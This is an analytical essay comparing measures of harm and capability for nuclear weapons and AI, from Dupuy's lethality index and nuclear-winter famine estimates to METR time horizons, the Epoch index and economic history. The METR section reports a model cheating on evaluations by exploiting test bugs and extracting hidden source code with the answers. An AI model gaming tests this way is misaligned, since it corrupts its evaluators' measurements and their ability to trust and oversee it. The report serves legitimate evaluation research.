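The American military historian Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel, worked out a method in 1964. The US Army was running a set of classified studies on the use of nuclear weapons in battle, and it hired his research group to supply the historical background. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, the group drew on 58 case studies by 21 authors. Its report, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), gives every major weapon since antiquity a score called the theoretical lethality index:

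Index = rate of fire × targets per strike × incapacitating effect × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The rate of fire is the number of strikes a weapon can deliver in an hour under ideal conditions, assuming unlimited ammunition. The number of targets per strike is how many people one strike would hit in a crowd where each person takes up four square feet. The incapacitating effect is the share of hits that put a person out of action, which Dupuy set at 0.2 for a sword and 0.8 for a modern rifle bullet. Accuracy is the chance that an aimed strike hits, and reliability is the chance that the weapon works.

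The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards, so a gun that reaches 1,000 yards has about twice the range factor of a sword. Dupuy chose this formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". For tanks and aircraft, he added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the vehicle's speed in miles per hour, and added a bonus for its ability to survive enemy fire.

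A machine gun of the First World War could fire 16,000 rounds an hour, after an allowance for overheating, at an effective range of 600 yards:

16,000 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.775 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 12,700

| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early handgun) | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Springfield rifle of 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
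| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| V-2 ballistic missile | 861,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear weapon | 48,550,000 |
| 1-megaton nuclear weapon | 661,500,000 |

The last entry is in the range of a hydrogen bomb. Dupuy calculated its index differently, leaving out range and rate of fire and counting only the blast of one explosion. He took the area of a circle with a radius of 5.5 miles, about 2.65 billion square feet, and divided it by four. The index is therefore the number of people who would fit inside the circle if they stood shoulder to shoulder. At the population density of New York City, the circle would hold fewer than three million.

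For nuclear weapons, then, the index measures area. Going from 20 kilotons to 1 megaton multiplies the yield by 50 and the index by 13.6, the same ratio as equivalent megatonnage gives. The index also overrates other weapons relative to nuclear bombs. A fighter-bomber scores a sixteenth as much as a Nagasaki-sized bomb because Dupuy credited it with an hour of continuous fire from eight machine guns, although a real one carried less than a minute's ammunition.

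### Why soldiers became harder to kill

Dupuy compared the index with casualties in real battles. He estimated that a cannon in the Napoleonic Wars caused about 24 casualties per day of battle, and that an American 105 mm howitzer in the Second World War caused about 20, although the howitzer's index is 160 times as high. Both estimates depend on rough assumptions about which weapons caused which wounds, but no plausible correction would make the howitzer's casualties 160 times the cannon's.

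His explanation was that soldiers had spread out. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) quotes a 1989 paper in which he gave one basic reason for dispersal, to reduce the effects of firepower on troops. The 1964 report compares typical forces of 100,000 men in four wars. The last column here shows the index divided by the area.

| War | Total index (millions) | Area occupied (square miles) | Index per square mile (millions) |
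|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8 | 0.7 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10 | 1.4 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 1.7 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 0.7 |

Between the first war and the last, the weapons became about 230 times as lethal and the armies spread over about 210 times as much ground. Dupuy thought tactics suited the weapons in both wars, but that in the two wars between them, generals had not yet adapted to rifles, machine guns and modern artillery.

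Trevor Dupuy later found that average daily casualty rates had fallen since 1600, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*. His 1964 figures don't show this decline. They put losses at 15 to 20 percent in Napoleonic battles and at 18 to 20.5 percent a day in the world wars. But the world war figures come from heavily engaged American units on their worst days, so they are a poor guide to the average.

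Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat*, tested the claim on a database of 605 engagements. He found that daily losses stayed roughly level from the 1600s to the Napoleonic Wars and declined only afterwards. He found no direct correlation between dispersion and casualties. Armies in the American Civil War had about as many men per kilometre of front as Napoleonic armies, yet they lost a smaller share of them per day. Lawrence suggests that fighting at longer range and using cover better also protected soldiers. This changes Dupuy's explanation, but the index still doesn't predict deaths, because people in danger adapt in several ways at once.

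Dupuy made one exception, for nuclear weapons. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization concluded that no earlier weapon had shifted the balance of power merely by being invented. Armies first had to build new tactics around each one, which usually took about twenty years. The nearest precedent was the fear of German bombers that helped Hitler get his way at Munich in 1938, but the war soon showed that the bombers had been overrated. Nuclear weapons had balanced a much larger Soviet army in Europe without anyone firing them. Dupuy added that the full significance of this was still unclear, because no war had tested it.

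The index helps explain why he treated the bomb separately. Two 1-megaton weapons together score higher than a Second World War corps of 100,000 men with all its tanks, guns and aircraft. City dwellers can't spread out to protect themselves without leaving the city, and the report warns that even troops facing such weapons might have to spread out so far that they could no longer fight effectively.

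### From yield to famine

Even for attacks on cities, a bomb's yield is a poor predictor of deaths. The Nagasaki bomb released about 40 percent more energy than the Hiroshima bomb and killed roughly half as many people. Hills sheltered part of Nagasaki, and Hiroshima suffered a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides.

Fires could also kill people thousands of miles from any explosion. If cities burn fiercely enough, soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further, and it can stay there for years. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail. Scientists in the 1980s called this a nuclear winter.

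In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They simulated how different amounts of soot would change the weather, then used the results in models of crops and fisheries. Assuming that countries would stop trading food, they calculated how many people the remaining food could keep alive and counted everyone else as dead. The total yields below are the number of weapons multiplied by the yield of each.

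| War | Weapons | Total yield | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from famine within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 1.5 megatons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger case | 250 of 100 kilotons | 25 megatons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 440 megatons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

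Each megaton starves about 170 million people in the smallest war but only about 12 million in the largest, partly because the number of people who could starve is limited. All the atmospheric nuclear tests together had about the same yield as the largest war, but they took place over decades, mostly in deserts and on remote islands, and caused no famine. Explosions with the same total yield can therefore cause billions of deaths by starvation or none, depending on what burns.

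Critics dispute how much soot a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species* reviews such estimates and notes that Jon Reisner and his colleagues predict less soot, spread less widely. Reisner's team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fire from one bomb over a suburban area and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Scientists who had worked with Xia replied that the simulated suburb contained too little to burn and that the simulation ended too soon for a firestorm to develop. The disagreement is partly about targets, because dense Asian city centres contain far more fuel per acre than American suburbs.

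The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by the US Congress, doesn't settle the argument. In the chain from explosion to famine, it finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke and in how ecosystems and societies would respond, which depends on human decisions. The uncertainty also accumulates from each step to the next. The assessment leaves out radioactive fallout. It recommends that American agencies run the competing models side by side.

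A government that kept ports open and gave animal feed to people would save many of those who starve in Xia's model. Her figures are best read as the number of people a war would put at risk if governments responded badly. If Reisner is right about the soot, the number would be far lower. Estimates of how many people a nuclear war could kill therefore differ by at least a factor of ten, even before accounting for how likely the war is.

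### How likely are the worst cases?

Nobody can calculate a lethality index for AI, because a model has no blast radius or rate of fire, and any deaths would depend on what people or agents did with it. For example, someone might use it to design a pathogen, or an AI system outside its developers' control might cause deaths while pursuing another goal. Expected harm puts these dangers on one scale, but people have to estimate the probabilities using their own judgment.

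The largest attempt to collect them is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. It published the results in 2023. The tournament included 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussing them in teams. They could win money for accurate short-term forecasts, for predicting others' answers, and for persuasive explanations.

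The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. These are the median probabilities up to 2100 that nuclear experts gave for nuclear war and AI experts gave for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
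| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. They disagreed about which was more likely to cause a catastrophe. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

To turn these probabilities into expected deaths, we also need to know how many people would die in a catastrophe that fell short of extinction. Call this number *D*, and take the world population as 8 billion:

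Expected deaths = (P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)) × *D* + P(extinction) × 8 billion

The definition implies that *D* is at least 800 million. At that minimum, the superforecasters' medians give about 37 million expected deaths for nuclear war and 44 million for AI. The experts' medians give about 104 million and 312 million. These figures are calculated from the published medians, not reported by the tournament, and they assume the same *D* for both technologies.

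AI has the higher expected harm under the superforecasters' numbers only if *D* is below about 1.1 billion. Xia's estimates for a large nuclear war are well above that, so using them would rank nuclear war higher. Under the experts' numbers, AI ranks higher whatever *D* is. The ranking therefore depends on which forecasters we believe, and possibly on how much soot a burning city produces.

Forecasters continued to disagree in later studies. In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. In a separate study published in 2024, experts gave a median probability of about 5 percent that a nuclear event would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and superforecasters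 gave about 1 percent. The tournament's threshold was 80 times as high, so its nuclear forecasts can't be compared directly with these.

### What the probabilities leave out

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved for the institute to compare the superforecasters with the experts, and it found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given about a 2 percent chance, and the experts about 9 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A system did so in July of that year. This is only a modest reason to give less weight to the superforecasters'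 low estimates of the risk from AI, because a system can be good at mathematics without being likely to kill anyone.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it showed another group the odds of some rare events and asked for an answer as "1 in so many", the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts' answers may vary less, but a measure that can change by a factor of several hundred thousand with the question is hard to use for comparing technologies.

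Expected harm also leaves out benefits. Suppose that a technology has a 1 percent chance of killing a billion people this century but saves a million lives a year for 75 years. Its expected harm is 10 million deaths, so it would score worse than a technology that does nothing, even though it saves 75 million people. This omission affects both nuclear weapons and AI, since supporters of nuclear deterrence believe that the bomb has prevented a third world war, and AI developers hope for new medicines. Subtracting lives saved from lives lost would include the benefits but hide the size of both totals, so a technology that killed a billion people and saved a billion others would score zero.

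### Do dead cities decide wars?

Ward Wilson, an American writer on nuclear weapons, raises a different problem with measuring weapons by how many people they could kill. He argues that destroying cities has almost never decided a war. His main case is Japan, where American bombers attacked 68 cities in the summer of 1945, most of them with conventional bombs. Wilson ranks Hiroshima second among them by civilian deaths and only seventeenth by the share of the city destroyed. Japan's leaders had put up with the loss of dozens of cities, and their Supreme Council did not meet to discuss surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima. By then the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan and invaded Manchuria, and the meeting began before news of the Nagasaki bomb arrived. Wilson concludes that Japan surrendered because the Soviet attack ruined its military and diplomatic plans.

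If he is right, a weapon's capacity to kill civilians is a poor measure of its military importance. Deterrence theorists reply that he is looking at damage already done. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued that the power to hurt works best when a government holds it in reserve, because an enemy gives way to avoid harm that is still to come. The political scientist Robert Jervis added that leaders can be deterred without believing that losing their cities would lose them the war, as long as they think nothing they could win would be worth the loss.

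Wilson answers that the threat has failed too. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. Defenders of deterrence point out that both attacks had limited aims. Egypt and Syria fought mainly for territory that Israel had occupied in 1967, and Argentina never threatened Britain itself, so neither Israel nor Britain had a strong reason to use nuclear weapons.

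Wilson's evidence is stronger on surrender than on deterrence, since a government that has already lost sixty cities is in a very different position from one that still has them all. But his opponents' case doesn't support using potential deaths as the measure either. On their account, a few dozen warheads that are certain to survive an attack may deter an enemy almost as well as several thousand, although several thousand could kill far more people.

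## Can cognitive capability serve as the measure?

Energy and deaths are natural measures for a bomb, and the ability to do mental work is the natural measure for AI because developers are trying to increase it. Two measures of this ability get most of the attention. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score.

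### Timing people to test machines

METR's measure is the time horizon, usually given for a 50 percent success rate. Thomas Kwa and his colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) reveal little about what a model can do in practice.

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

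P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and *b* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a four-hour task, a 33 percent chance on an eight-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

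In January 2026 METR (2026) published a new set of estimates based on 228 tasks. They include these:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

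On these figures, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are new to the work, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in an office.

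### Eleven hours or 270?

By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models accurately. That month it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

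Cheating made the problem worse. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

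| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

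METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). For one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for other AI models. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A longer list of software tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

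### Is a ten-hour model twice as good as a five-hour one?

Time horizons have a ratio scale, because they are measured in minutes or hours and a horizon of zero means that the model can't do even the shortest task. A ten-hour horizon is therefore twice a five-hour one, but the doubling is in task length, and difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps multiply the horizon by ten.

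The practical effect need not double either. On the curve above, raising the horizon from five hours to ten raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 83 to 91 percent. This would save a little time at a company whose staff check every result, and would reduce failures by almost half at one that checks nothing.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks affects the trend more. When METR moved to a set of 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57 percent, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days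 to 89.

### A score without a zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks. No single benchmark is useful for long, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI deals with this much as an exam board compares students who sat different papers. It assigns every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once:

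Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores. The index therefore has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale is fixed by setting water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100.

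In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. That is 11 percent higher than GPT-5's score, but it doesn't make Astra 11 percent more capable, because the same gap would be 34 percent if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score. Differences are meaningful on an interval scale like this one, so we can say that Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is slightly smaller than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

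*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb for converting the index into time. Among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By this rule, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would be 3.4 doublings, making its horizon about ten times as long.

Naam doubts that such conversions describe real work. Using internal company data, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap is expected, because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the newcomers in METR's measurements. Even a tenfold difference would leave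 a factor of three or four unexplained.

### What would a warhead score?

Better tests could fix many of these problems, but they wouldn't help us compare AI with nuclear weapons, because a bomb has no cognitive capability. Its time horizon on METR's tasks would be zero, and it would rank below every score on Epoch AI's index. Any chatbot that can answer one question would therefore outrank every nuclear arsenal. Training compute led to the same absurd result for much the same reason.

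The best fix is to measure a technology by how much it speeds up the development of other technologies. Even a tool that can't think, such as a microscope, can score well on this measure. If scientists with a new tool make as much progress in one year as they would have made in two without it, the tool has an acceleration factor of 2. A tool that makes no difference has a factor of 1.

Nuclear weapons would probably score only slightly above 1. The effort to design them did help other fields. Mathematicians at Los Alamos developed the Monte Carlo method, which uses random samples to approximate difficult calculations, and ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, was first used for a hydrogen bomb calculation. But the finished weapons don't help anyone invent anything. The repaired measure can therefore rank the two technologies, though it does so by ignoring destruction.

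### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI would score very highly. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The paper illustrates this pace by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

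They compare the growth of human and AI research effort, meaning the amount of mental work that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. For AI, they multiply two trends. The computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work at the same quality as it did the year before. AI research effort therefore grows about 25-fold a year.

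They describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 percent a year, compared with 4 percent for human effort. The ratio is smaller if we measure growth in doublings. Human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort would double every 2.6 months, which is about 82 times faster. The argument works with either number.

While AI does only a small share of research, its rapid growth hardly affects total research effort. That changes once AI effort matches human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think will probably happen within two decades. From then on, the total would grow nearly as fast as AI effort.

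Progress wouldn't grow as fast as research effort, because research has diminishing returns. Scientists tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade.

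A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. Human research effort grows about 50-fold in a century at 4 percent a year. If that growth is just enough to keep progress steady, then making a century's progress in a decade takes at least ten times the effort at every stage. By the end of the decade, effort would have to be at least 500 times its starting level, even before allowing for duplicated work.

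In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI effort then grows only fivefold a year. That is still a ten-million-fold increase over a decade. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, so the projected increase is a thousand times what they think necessary.

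A faster scenario adds a feedback loop, in which AI systems that do research improve AI software, and the improved software makes them better researchers. The loop could fade quickly if each generation improves the next by less. For example, one generation might double the performance of the next, which might then improve its successor only 1.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that such a loop would make progress accelerate.

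### Waiting for the experiment

The strength of their conclusion depends on whether more thinking can make up for slow experiments. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designers are. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Making half the work instantaneous only doubles the overall speed. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90 percent of the work. Kwa, the METR researcher, similarly argues that faster coding can raise Anthropic's output only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

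MacAskill and Moorhouse's extra factor of ten rests on the assumption that more mental work can make up for slow experiments. They expect AI researchers to design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and robots. These are good reasons to expect some substitution, but where no substitute exists, even a thousand times more thinking than necessary would not help.

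They also reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could compensate for slow ones in medicine. That makes "a century of progress" a problematic unit, because there is no agreed way to weigh a hundred years of theorems against a hundred years of new medicines. A mathematician and a patient could disagree about whether the same decade contained a century of progress.

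### Has AI research sped up?

AI research is a good place to look for acceleration because most of its experiments run on computers and don't need patients. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

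METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4.

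We can compare growth rates like this even though the index has no zero, because a growth rate depends only on differences between scores. But the comparison assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its very uncertain guess is that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Spending also covers staff, data and experiments, so ruling out training compute doesn't rule out their explanation.

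Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. For example, if AI made 55 percent of the company's work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the company as a whole would work only about twice as fast.

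Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

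According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

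## How do economists and historians rank technologies?

Faster laboratory work affects most people only when others use its results. Economists and historians start from those effects, asking how widely a technology spread, how much richer it made people, or how sharply it changed the course of history. Several have quantified the answers.

### One technology, many uses

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General purpose technologies* (2005) turns their account into three tests. The technology should spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and make it easier to invent other products and processes.

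Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a definition of general purpose technology that Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published in 2005, which distinguishes wide use from many uses. Light bulbs are in almost every room but only provide light, while electricity also runs lifts and charges phones. Under this definition, a general purpose technology has much room for improvement at first and comes into wide use only eventually, so the definition is hard to apply confidently to a young technology.

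Steam power, electricity and computers all qualify as general-purpose technologies. Nuclear weapons pass the test of continued improvement, since they improved enormously between 1945 and 1960, but they don't qualify because only a few governments own them and they have very few uses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that most people don't count nuclear power either. A factory that switches to nuclear electricity gets the same current as before and has no reason to change how it works.

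The tests don't rank the technologies that pass. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared American electrification, which they date from 1894 to 1930, with the computer era since 1971. Electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries, but the price of computing fell much faster than the price of electricity. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than at other times, and it slowed at the start of each. A major technology can therefore be in use for years before it raises measured productivity growth.

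### How much growth came from steam?

Growth accounting measures how much of an economy's growth came from a particular source. Output per worker can rise because each worker has more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment produce more. A technology can contribute in both ways:

Contribution = (equipment's share of national income × growth in equipment per worker) + productivity gain from the technology itself

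*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applies this method to Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and income from steam engines made up about 2.2 percent of national income. The first part is therefore 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percent a year.

The second part comes from the falling cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, running one horsepower for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, when Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower:

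(£7.9 − £4.0) × 9.66 million ≈ £37.7 million ≈ 1.84 percent of GDP

Spread over 40 years, this adds about 0.05 percent a year. Crafts does the same for railways, which ran on steam. All figures in the table are percentages per year.

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
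| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The steam engine contributed almost nothing to growth during the Industrial Revolution, though it is the period's symbol. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but early engines burned so much coal that steam did not catch up with water power until around 1830. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years, or about 100 in the published version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). The delay for electricity in America was about 40 years.

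Computers and telecommunications contributed 0.68 percent a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's yearly contribution in its best period. If we add up the yearly rates, computers contributed roughly 25 percent in less than 30 years, compared with about 21 percent from steam over 150 years. The comparison is rough, because the computer figures cover American businesses and adjust prices for the quality of the machines, which makes computers' contribution look slightly larger.

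Growth accounting also leaves out most indirect effects, such as the gains from redesigning a factory around a new source of power. And it doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without steam, because the money spent on engines would have gone into something else.

### America without railways

In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to answer that kind of question for American railways. He invented a measure called the social saving, which Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, defines as the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without the innovation:

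Social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought after the innovation

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel pointed out that wide use doesn't prove great value. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic but made the country hardly any richer. The value of a technology therefore depends on how much better it is than the next best alternative.

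Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to move United States freight in 1890 without railroads. He put this "social saving" at no more than 4.7 percent of gross national product, or about $560 million out of about $12 billion, not counting passengers. An economy growing at 4 percent a year would make up the difference in about 15 months. Farm goods shipped between regions accounted for about 1 percent of gross national product, and the rest was local farm traffic and a rough allowance for other freight. The estimate assumes that shippers could have used rivers and canals as well as horse-drawn wagons. With wagons alone, the saving would have been more than a third of national income.

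Even this estimate assumes that Americans would have farmed the same land and shipped the same crops. Fogel therefore studied maps and found routes for 37 extra canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth building without railways. Once he allowed for these canals, better roads and the abandonment of remote farmland, the saving from railways on local farm traffic could be as low as 0.8 percent of national product.

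The social saving tends to overstate the benefit of a big invention because it assumes people would buy the same amount at the old price, when they would buy less. Suppose the price of transport falls by 90 percent and people buy ten times as much, so their total spending stays the same. Consumer surplus, the standard measure of benefit, is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. It rises by only ln(10) ÷ 9, or about 26 percent, of the social saving. For a 10 percent price cut, the figure would be 95 percent. The overstatement is therefore largest for the technologies that people are most likely to call revolutionary.

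But it also leaves out some benefits. By 1897 the retailer Sears was selling thousands of kinds of goods through a 786-page catalogue, which would have been very difficult with canals. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) instead looks at market access, meaning how cheaply each county could trade with all the others. It found that a 10 percent improvement in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about 11 percent.

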